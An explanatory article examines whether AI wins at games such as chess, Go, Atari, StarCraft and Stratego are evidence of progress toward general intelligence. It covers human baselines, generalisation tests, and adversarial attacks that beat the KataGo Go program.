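# Game wins as evidence of progress towards general intelligence

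## The claim and the steps it takes

Computers have beaten strong human players at draughts, chess, Go, poker and many video games. A game win is a result in which a system outscores or defeats a stated human opponent or baseline at a stated game. Game wins are easy to report, and journalists, companies and researchers have often presented one as a stage on the way to general intelligence, the ability to do well, or learn to do well, across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Some go further and make a stage claim, which puts the machine level with a child of some age, a school grade or an animal species, and may add a date for the next stage. Critics reply that a win at one game doesn't place a machine at any stage of cognitive development. People have been having this argument in much the same terms since about 1960.

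At the end of the paper that proposed what became the Turing test, Alan Turing (1950) hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but he did not know where they should start. Many people, he wrote, favoured "a very abstract activity, like the playing of chess". The alternative was to give a machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He thought that people should try both.

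In a 1948 version of his imitation game, Turing used chess to compare people with machines. A player had to work out whether the opponent was a person or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that somebody carried out by hand. The human opponent had to be a rather poor player. According to *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026), this restriction makes human play depend more on search through possible moves, as the machine's does. If that is right, the comparison worked partly because the restriction made the two opponents more alike.

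Turing meant only the child machine to grow up, and nothing on that last page makes skill at chess a stage in its education. Later writers combined the two ideas. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman opened their 1963 anthology, *Computers and Thought*, with a "continuum of intelligence" on which the programs of the day stood at the low end and human intelligence was a milestone further along. Even the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of their fiercest critics, listed playing games in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) among the simple kinds of behaviour "characteristic of children and sometimes animals".

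Chess had a special place on this scale. In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon called it the intellectual game par excellence, so anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The historian Nathan Ensmenger's *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) quotes the line, which it dates to 1973, as part of a much older habit of treating chess ability as a strong sign of general intelligence. The Computer History Museum traces the pioneers' view to a Western philosophical tradition in which reason separates people from animals, which makes logic look like the basis of intelligence. Their own program was far from successful. Dreyfus reports that it lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

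Claude Shannon, who wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, argued in 1950 that people generally believe that chess requires thinking, so a machine that played it well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". The second option is always open, so a win can show either that the machine has the ability or that the game never required it.

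In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, a top Go professional, 4–1 in Seoul. Experts had thought a machine at that level was at least ten years away.

### How the machines play

Deep Blue relied on search. A program of this type lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function then scores how good the position at the end of each line looks. The program works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself, and plays the move with the best resulting score. This rule is called minimax. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the whole design to a 1952 paper by Turing. No computer can search chess to the end. Ensmenger takes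 a typical master game as 84 single moves with about 38 legal choices at each, which makes 38 to the power 84 lines of play, a number with 133 digits.

This method worked poorly for Go. Go programs improved sharply after 2006, when researchers began to sample lines of play instead of trying every move. The next jump came from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to the reward. In self-play, the system practices against copies of itself. AlphaGo combined sampling with a neural network, a large adjustable mathematical function trained to judge positions and suggest moves.

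Reinforcement learning is recognisably Turing's idea for the child machine. Turing described a machine in which a reward signal makes the preceding events more likely to recur and a punishment signal makes them less likely, and he had taught one such machine "a few things". The two routes of 1950 were therefore combined in engineering as well as in how people talked. The best players of abstract games now learned by reward, and it became natural to say that they "taught themselves". But Turing also noted that if rewards and punishments are the teacher's only way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. This would be a miserable way for a child to learn a poem, but it hardly matters in a board game, because the computer can play millions of games and the rules determine the result of each one.

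Deep Blue and AlphaGo were both narrow systems, built or trained for one task. The opposite ideal, a system that does not depend on a narrow problem domain, is also old. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) traces it to John McCarthy, another founder of the field. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine with general intelligence at about the human level, though definitions differ. The systems that have come closest to it so far grew out of language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. One model can translate, write programs and answer questions without being built separately for each task.

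### Four steps from a win to a date

The reasoning that leads from a game to a forecast usually appears in one breath. Written out, it has four steps:

1. A machine wins a game.
2. So it has the ability that people use to win that game.
3. So it stands at some stage of general intelligence.
4. So the next stage is due by some date.

Each step in the argument needs its own support. The step from the win to the ability depends on how skill and competence are related. Skill is how well a system performs one task, and competence is the wider ability that a person with the same skill would normally have. A person who beats a chess champion can almost certainly explain the rules, plan ahead in other settings and learn a similar game quickly. This is true of people but may not be true of a machine. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the same point in terms of performance and competence.

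Inferring a stage from an ability requires something like Feigenbaum and Feldman's continuum, an ordering that includes both children and machines and on which the ability determines the machine's place. A machine could have a real and fairly broad ability, such as planning in any game with clear rules, and still have no place on such an ordering because it lacks things that every three-year-old has. The last step is to predict when the next stage will arrive. Even if the machine has been placed correctly, this requires knowing something about the rate of progress and what lies in between. In 1957, Simon was already predicting that a chess program would be world champion within ten years.

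The steps can fail separately. Someone may grant that AlphaGo had much of what people mean by judgement in Go and still deny that this put it at any stage of development. The conclusion may also be true even if the reasoning behind it was bad, which has made the history of this dispute confusing.

### The first-step fallacy

The classic objection came from machine translation. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel reviewed that field in 1960 and found that early progress had convinced many researchers that a working system was very close. He called this an illusion, because the many problems they had solved were the simplest ones and the "few" that remained were very hard. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) credits Bar-Hillel with naming the mistake. Dreyfus explains that calling something a first step already assumes that a last step will succeed.

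Dreyfus made the better-known comparison in his earlier paper. Feigenbaum and Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards flight to the moon. (In later versions the climber is a monkey.) The man is closer to the moon, but he has no reason to think that more climbing will get him there.

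Dreyfus then argued that AI faced a break in the path, as at the top of the tree, where the method stops working and something else has to replace it. The alternative was a continuous path on which each gain takes more effort than the last, like acceleration towards the speed of light. Game playing, problem solving and translation had all shown dramatic early success and then stalled, and pattern recognition had been hard from the start. He thought this was because a human chess player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, through a vague awareness of the whole position, and only then counts out moves one by one, while digital computers could only count.

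Later programs have weakened this part of the case. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by counting through an enormous number of positions with a good evaluation function, without anything like human zeroing in. AlphaGo's network picked out promising moves before the search examined them, which looks much like what Dreyfus had said digital computers could not do. Papert had already published a rebuttal in 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, which made fun of an argument that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

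Dreyfus was wrong about where the obstacle lay, but his objection to the inference survives, and Deep Blue arguably strengthens it. If a machine can win at chess without the ability that people use, the move from step 1 to step 2 is unsafe in the very case that Newell, Shaw and Simon had chosen as the best one. Still, showing that an obstacle is possible is not evidence that one exists, and a critic who predicts failure needs support for that prediction as much as an enthusiast who predicts success.

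Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, updated the objection in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The paper lists four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts, the first being that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are three systems that people had described as steps towards general AI: Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. She writes that when people see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area, they often assume the field is that much closer to general AI. Like Dreyfus, she names common sense as the obstacle this assumption overlooks, meaning the basic grasp of space, time, causes and other agents that infants have.

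### Replies to Mitchell

Mitchell spends only a few paragraphs on this fallacy, and her three examples are not much alike. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the third, GPT-3, which could do few-shot learning. Given a few worked examples of a task in its input, it could often handle new cases without further training. Ngo thought it misguided to deny that this was a step towards general intelligence. His objection is a good one because general intelligence includes learning unfamiliar tasks, and few-shot learning is a crude form of that, however impressive GPT-3's output was. Beating Kasparov was not. Ngo did accept part of Mitchell's argument as it applies to games. He wrote that people underestimate the gap between tasks with near-infinite data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks where data is scarce. This is Turing's point about rewards again, since self-play can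 supply plentiful data in a game but most tasks in life have no similar source.

A forum post of the same year, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, defends even the chess result. It argues that once researchers had solved chess, they could fairly easily apply the same techniques to other problems that yield to tree search, much as a solution to certain problems in computer science can be converted into a solution to every other problem in the class. That is how DeepMind got so quickly from AlphaGo to MuZero, a program that learned chess, Go and Atari games without knowing the rules in advance. This seems right, and it means that a game win is progress on a whole class of problems, though all of them have clear moves and a clear score.

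The reviewer also supposes that chess-like tasks are one in 100,000 (0.001%) of those that a general intelligence should manage, and that GPT-3 manages 1%. On these figures, which the reviewer offers as guesses, GPT-3 is three factors of ten beyond chess and two short of full generality. A bigger problem is that even a correct share of tasks doesn't show whether the method that reached 1% can reach the rest, which is the question behind the first-step objection. The reviewer agrees that the fallacy "is real" and compares it to the planning fallacy, in that researchers expect progress to continue at the same rate when they should expect diminishing returns.

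Mitchell, a sceptic, holds that chess and Go proved relatively easy for machines, however hard people find them. Ngo also replied that, if so, one should be open to the possibility that mathematics and physics are easy for machines too. Another reader objected that chess and Go are finite games on small boards and mathematics is open-ended, but events have favoured Ngo on mathematics.

By December 2026, general-purpose AI models had matched people at games they had never seen before and had proved major open conjectures in mathematics. The first-step objection is about what a game win can show, and is no reason to think these systems are weak.

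## What is measured when a machine beats people at a game

Whether a machine beats people at a game depends on which people it faced, which rules applied and how much practice each side had. Headlines usually omit most of these conditions, but changing just one can turn a superhuman result into a poor one. Old Atari video games are the clearest example, because researchers have scored dozens of programs on them with the same formula.

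### Which people

The formula gives the human-normalised score, which rescales a game score so that random play is 0% and a chosen human baseline is 100%:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Suppose random play at a game earns 10 points, a hired tester earns 110, the world record is 1,010 and a machine scores 210. Measured against the tester, the machine gets 100 × (210 − 10) / (110 − 10), or 200%, but the same score measured against the record is 100 × (210 − 10) / (1,010 − 10), or 20%.

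*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in Nature in 2015 by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, describes DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. DQN used the same design and settings for every game, though the team trained a fresh network for each. The human baseline was a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played rounds of up to five minutes with the sound off. Mnih and colleagues scored DQN on a scale where random play was 0% and the tester's play was 100%, and they treated 75% as broadly comparable to human play. DQN passed that mark in 29 of the 49 games, a remarkable result for one design in 2015. So "human-level control" meant scoring at least 75% on a scale set by one briefly practised tester, in a bit more than half of the games. The scores ranged from about 2,500%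 at Video Pinball to 0% at Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to explore for some time before earning any points.

The tester scored far below the best human players. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) applied the usual formula, which sets the tester's score at 100%, to the human world records for 58 games. The records had a median of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%, while Rainbow, a leading successor to DQN, had a median of about 200%. The paper proposed setting the world record at 100% instead. On that scale, its improved program, Rainbow-IQN, had a median of 3.1% and beat the record in four games.

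The human record is a harsh baseline, since almost every player would fall short of it and some records took several hours of play to set. It's the right standard for "superhuman" play but would be a strange one for "human-level" play.

Some of the shortfall came from how researchers trained these programs. To keep learning stable, they limited every reward to between −1 and 1. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300, which this limit reduced to 1, so the program got more reward by knocking pins down one at a time. Its low score therefore doesn't show that the method couldn't learn the game. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports a Bowling score of about 262 for a later program, MEME, after the same amount of training.

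*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first program to beat the standard human baseline at all 57 games in the usual set. Two earlier programs had beaten it at 51 and 52 games, but often learned almost nothing at the rest. Their high averages hid this, because a score of 1,000% at one game makes up for zeros at several others. Agent57 received an extra internal reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and a controller learned how much exploring each game needed. Beating the baseline at every game was a real gain in breadth, but the baseline was modest, and Badia and colleagues acknowledge that it may understate what people can do.

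A match against a named champion removes the need to choose a baseline, but "superhuman" can still mean different things. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online strategy game that beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The human in the second match won 36% of the games. It is reasonable to call the program superhuman because it was better than its opponents, but many readers will imagine a more one-sided result.

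### Which rules

Small technical rules can change an Atari score a lot. In an easy game such as Atlantis, the program never dies, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute one. The emulator was also fully predictable, so a program could memorise a winning sequence of button presses. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with randomly repeated button presses, the full set of controls and no signal for losing a life, its median score relative to the world records fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. That drop is nearly as large as the gain from DQN to Rainbow under matching conditions.

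In bigger matches, the organisers may leave out part of the game. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none at Dota 2, a five-a-side video game in which each player controls a hero with its own abilities. The match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which cut the number of ways to fill the two teams from about 22 quadrillion to about 4.9 million. Both sides played under the same restriction, so OG did lose to a stronger team, but it had won its title at a much larger game.

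Bridge is a more extreme case. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* notes that an AI beat world champions in 2022 at a version of the game without bidding. Partners normally use bidding to tell each other about their hands, so this version left out much of what makes bridge hard.

Rules also govern what a machine can see and how fast it can act. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players 5–0 each in December 2018, on a single map and with one of the game's three races. This version of AlphaStar received information about everything visible on the map at once, while a human player sees only the part under the camera. It acted less often than the professionals on average, but it could act in very fast, precise bursts in battle. A version that had to move a camera lost its one exhibition game the following month.

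DeepMind then tightened the conditions, and Oriol Vinyals and colleagues reported the results later in 2019 in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar had to use the in-game camera, could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, and played all three races anonymously on the public server. It ranked above 99.8% of rated players. This ranking is weaker evidence that AlphaStar could beat top professionals than its earlier 5–0 win over one, but it is better evidence of strategic skill, because speed and vision explain less of the result.

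### How much practice

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a 2017 paper by Brenden Lake and colleagues, compares how much practice a person and the program DQN had at Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DQN trained for about 924 hours of game time and a human tester for two, yet DQN scored less than 10% of the tester's result. Improved versions of DQN later reached 83% and then 172%, again with hundreds of hours of play. Lake and colleagues thought that even a winning score would leave out how quickly the person had learned, which they considered important.

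The tester started with useful knowledge. As Toromanoff and colleagues point out, Atari's designers made the games for people who already know that ladders are for climbing and that skulls probably mean danger. A new network has none of this knowledge. The tester's two hours therefore measure how fast an adult can learn with a lifetime of experience, while the network's 924 hours measure learning almost from scratch. This difference matters a great deal when inferring an ability from a win, because people who pick up a game in an afternoon are showing that they can use what they already know.

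Machines no longer always need hundreds of hours of practice to match a human tester at Atari. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Weirui Ye and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learned a model of each game and used it to plan. After about two hours of play, its mean score over 26 games was 194% of the human baseline and its median was 109%. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Max Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, which reached a similar level using a larger network and learning from the same experience many times. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 raised the mean to 243% and the median to 129%.

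The averages still obscure weak results at individual games, and the set of 26 games leaves out Montezuma's Revenge. After two hours of play at Frostbite, EfficientZero scored about 300 points and BBF about 2,400, compared with a human baseline of about 4,300. Frostbite, the game Lake chose, is evidently hard for these programs.

A single program's score also depends on how much it has practised. The figures below come from *Human-level Atari 200x faster*. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so 200 million frames is about 39 days of continuous play, 1 billion is a little over six months, and 90 billion is about 48 years.

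| Game | Agent57, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion frames | MEME, 200 million frames | MEME, 1 billion frames |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alien | 3,094 | 252,890 | 41,049 | 83,683 |
| Asteroids | 2,423 | 105,058 | 217,587 | 364,492 |
| Beam Rider | 2,057 | 283,845 | 68,535 | 51,870 |
| Bowling | 34 | 240 | 262 | 262 |

The usual human baseline at Alien is about 7,100 points. Agent57 scores well below that after six months of play and about 35 times that after 48 years. MEME needed far less practice to do well. At Asteroids it beat Agent57's 48-year score after 39 days of play, though at Beam Rider it never came close to Agent57's. A claim that a program "plays Alien at a superhuman level" is therefore incomplete without the amount of training.

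### A full case: Ataraxos

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. In 2022, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues announced in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* that the game "has now been mastered" by DeepMind's program DeepNash, which had reached the top three on the online platform Gravon. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who had played against DeepNash, said in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that he expected it to do very well at a world championship. But a program can rank high online without beating the best player, and Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues wrote in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that top humans had remained ahead.

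Ataraxos, a program by Sokota and colleagues, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost one and drew four. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 85%, a margin that Sokota and colleagues call unprecedented at the top level. The match took place in July 2025, according to Clubic, and the paper appeared in Nature on September 30, 2026.

The conditions were good and, if anything, favoured Niemeijer. The games used the full rules and normal time limits of the main Stratego website, and were spread over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare. He received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He also knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it again. De Boer considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. If each of the 16 games with a winner had been a fair coin toss, Ataraxos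 would have had about a 0.026% chance of winning at least 15. This figure is only a rough guide, because Niemeijer was changing his play and the games were therefore not independent. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

Ataraxos learned by self-play, which is difficult in games with hidden information. As in rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against one opponent may lose to another, so two copies that keep adjusting to each other can cycle through the same strategies. Sokota and colleagues prevented this by first pulling the program strongly towards random play while allowing large changes, then reducing both the pull and the size of the changes. One network learned to arrange the pieces, another to move them, and a third to guess the opponent's hidden pieces.

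Before each move, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the third network. It plays out about 1,000 continuations, up to 40 single moves deep, and averages the estimated value of the resulting positions for each candidate move. It then shifts its probabilities towards the better moves and picks a move at random according to those probabilities. All this takes a little over a second.

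The two players differed most in how much they had practised. Ataraxos trained on 163 million games. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, so Ataraxos trained on roughly 900 times as many. The training run was still small by machine standards. It used about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash and cost only a few thousand dollars. The win is strong evidence of skill at Stratego, but we can infer little from it about how quickly the program could learn from the amount of experience a person gets.

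Sokota and colleagues' claim about generality concerns their techniques. They used the same approach to build programs for three other games, training new networks for each, and they call all of these programs Ataraxos. The program for Barrage Stratego, a shorter variant, beat three top human players. The one for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, set a new best result for AI, and the one for the Chinese card game *dou dizhu* beat the leading bots. Even within Stratego, the team trained the networks for arranging and moving pieces separately because it regarded these as "two unrelated tasks".

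The paper concludes that the method behind Ataraxos brings practical AI within reach for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed", but it does not claim that Ataraxos has general intelligence or has reached any stage of it. The need for a simulator reflects the gap Ngo described between games and tasks where data is scarce. The team aimed for about 10 million board updates a second in its Stratego simulator, and nobody has a comparable simulator for a business negotiation.

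Some of the coverage went further. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, an article from MIT's news office, Zewe (2026) wrote that the system also outperformed top human players in other strategic games, although the paper reports such matches in only one other game, Barrage. The Russian newspaper Российская газета opened *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026) by declaring that AI intends to surpass its human creator in everything. Gabriele Farina, the paper's senior author, was more careful. RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej* quotes him as saying that people must be able to judge the basis of the program's decisions before they use it, and that there is still a long way to go.

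## Whether the skill survives a change to the game

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Someone who has learned the game can still play if the paddle is moved slightly higher. Changes like this can help test whether a program wins by using the ability a person would use. If it does, small changes to the game should lower its score only slightly, and changes that make the game easier should not lower it at all.

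### Early tests on Breakout

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested this with five variations of Breakout, including one that moved the paddle and one that put a wall in the middle of the screen. They trained two kinds of program on the standard game. A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method of the time, learned which actions tended to pay off in which situations. The Schema Network learned rules of cause and effect between objects, such as what happens to a ball when it hits something, and used them to plan. With no further training, it handled the variations better than A3C did, though it had the advantage of a separate vision system that picked out the objects for it.

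*Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) reports that a network trained with A3C scored over 400 points at standard Breakout but never more than 3 on the variants. Further training on the variants didn't fix this, and in some cases what the network had already learned made the variants harder to learn.

### HackAtari

The Breakout result covers only one game and one method, A3C. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, which included people, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. The source code of the old Atari games is not public, so the team changed values in the console's memory while a game was running. Their toolkit, HackAtari, offers more than 224 variations of 33 games, and the main comparison used 32 variations of 17 games. Most of these make the game easier. In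 Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stop. In Frostbite, the ice floes line up and stay still. Other changes, such as a new colour for the player's character, shouldn't matter to anyone who understands the game.

The programs included DQN, five other deep reinforcement learning agents, and several "object-centred" agents, which receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the full picture. Most had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, or about 39 days of play. Blüml and colleagues then tested them, without further training, on the original and the variations.

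The human comparison used data from 128 of the 160 people recruited online. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played one variation of it for 15 minutes. People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, and much better in 11 of those. The table gives the average scores of two of the agents and of people on the original game and the variation.

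| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: cars stop | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
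| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

### What went wrong in Pong

Pong is a simple version of table tennis in which each side moves a paddle up and down. The first side to reach 21 points wins, and the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. The computer opponent always moves its paddle towards the height of the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. An agent can therefore return the ball by tracking either the ball or the opponent's paddle, and both methods earn about the same reward in training.

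In HackAtari's version of Pong, the opponent stays still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball follows the same rules, and the opponent is, if anything, easier to beat. But five of the six deep agents went from winning to losing heavily, because they had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle. DQN, for example, went from winning by about 19 points to losing by about 15.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. The system relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer during training, and fails when the cue no longer does. This can be hard to detect. In Pong, importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a decision, had marked the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to be using the right information. Their reliance on the opponent's paddle became obvious only when somebody changed the opponent's behaviour.

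Pong is the clearest case because the picture looks much the same after the change. Some other failures are harder to interpret. When the player's boxer in Boxing turned red, the scores of all six deep agents fell from between 77 and 99 to slightly below zero. A network that has only seen one set of colours may be unable to find its own boxer, in which case its low score would be weak evidence of how well it had learned the game. The object-centred agents support this reading, since changes of colour had very little effect on them.

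A different problem appears in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey while monkeys attack her, and she earns points for punching them. Blüml and colleagues note that the agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. When the monkeys were removed, the agents scored almost nothing, although people found the level easier. The agents had learned to collect points from monkeys, but anyone who saw only the high score would have credited them with learning to rescue the joey.

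### How fair the comparison with people is

Blüml and colleagues measured how much each player's score changed, after subtracting what random play would earn:

change = [(new score − random score on the variation) − (old score − random score on the original)] / |old score − random score on the original|

Random play at Pong scores about −20.6 on both versions. On the changed version, DQN's score fell from 39.6 points above random to 5.6 above, a drop of 86%, while people's rose from 5.4 above to 8.4 above, a gain of 55%. Their final scores were close, at −15 for DQN and −12 for people. After almost half an hour of practice, people were still losing badly at Pong, and DQN without its shortcut was about as bad. At Space Invaders, DQN lost most of its score and still beat people. The study is therefore good evidence that people's skill carried over and the agents' mostly did not, but much weaker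 evidence about who played the changed games better.

The procedure also favoured people. They always played the variation last, so some of their gain may be ordinary practice. They could keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' networks were frozen. The study's sample instruction page, for Freeway, told players that all the cars would be stopped, which DQN could not be told. Only eight or nine people played each game, so the margins of error are wide. For the easier Frostbite, the 95% interval runs from about 1,400 to 15,300 points.

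These problems probably affect the size of the gap more than its direction. Practice might explain a modest improvement at Pong, but not why a program that gets a chicken across moving traffic 27 times fails to get it across even once when the traffic has stopped.

### The agents that held up better

IMPALA, which uses a more complex network than DQN, did best among the deep agents. Its average human-normalised score stayed above the level of professional games testers even on the variations, although it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games in the human comparison. A program that starts at several times the human baseline can lose half its score and still be above it. The changes made little difference to IMPALA at Pong and Freeway, so learning from reward doesn't always produce the shortcut. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method may be responsible, but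 they did not test this.

SCoBots, object-centred agents that choose their actions with decision trees, had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. Other object-centred agents often did much worse when the game's behaviour changed, and none of them reliably adapted as people did. Giving an agent the objects evidently helps, but the agent can still learn the wrong relation between them.

The experiments support the claim that a high score on the original game is poor evidence that an agent can play a slightly different one. The paper's title claims far more. It is close to true by definition, though, because a footnote on the first page defines "intelligence" as the ability to adapt to structural simplifications that people handle easily and deep agents fail at.

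*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games and tested them on HackAtari variations. *JAXtari* (2026) still describes generalisation as a central challenge for reinforcement learning.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is a good test of whether a program with real strategic depth would break as easily as Atari agents, which a sceptic could call weak players with good reflexes. KataGo learned by self-play and searches ahead before each move. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely.

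In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) kept the rules the same but changed the opponent. They trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's internals. The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under a technical method of counting points. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without search. The team then blocked the trick and trained another adversary.

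The second adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was usually above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped sharply just one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a search setting where it plays well above the best human level. With about 2,400 times as much search, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

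The adversary is very bad at Go. Amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals. No single ranking of Go ability fits all these results, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a win at Go to rank players on general intelligence, which is much broader.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players later reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo and several other strong programs. The attack therefore works because the programs generally misjudge ring-shaped groups, and it does not depend on one memorised sequence of moves.

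The weakness was hard to find. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many players had studied with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Finding it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Nobody can run a similar search against a human champion, who can't play millions of games or be stopped from learning between them, so we don't know what it would find. But a champion who lost to the ring trick once would be unlikely to keep losing to it.

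### How far the defences worked

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions containing rings. This worked well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries.

An updated adversary, still using rings, won 56% of its games against the KataGo network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched heavily. Another adversary found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of its games against an earlier network at a lower search setting.

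In the second defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other's latest version for nine rounds. The last adversary still won 42% of games against KataGo with heavy search. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo searched modestly but only 4% when it searched eight times as much. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new system played at roughly top human level but lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

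The defences did help. Attacks required more resources, and some stopped working when KataGo searched more. But KataGo did not learn the general idea that a ring can be surrounded like any other group. The different rings look much alike to a human player, and Tseng and colleagues say that it is easy to teach a novice to defend against them. KataGo apparently had to learn them one variety at a time. These results stop at the May 2024 network and do not show how vulnerable later versions are.

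### The 2026 match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. News outlets were still covering the win in September, with headlines such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. KataGo's loss should not be grouped with the ring attacks as another case of a superhuman program breaking down.

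Shin started with two stones already on the board, a handicap that Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts at roughly 18 points. The broadcast's computer model gave him a 99% chance of winning before play began. He still lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. KataGo therefore made up at least part of the deficit in every game, so its skill survived this change to the normal game well.

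In the second game, Shin played out a standard opening of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room for complications. He did not use a trick like Pelrine's. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that he said before the match that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he said afterwards that he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

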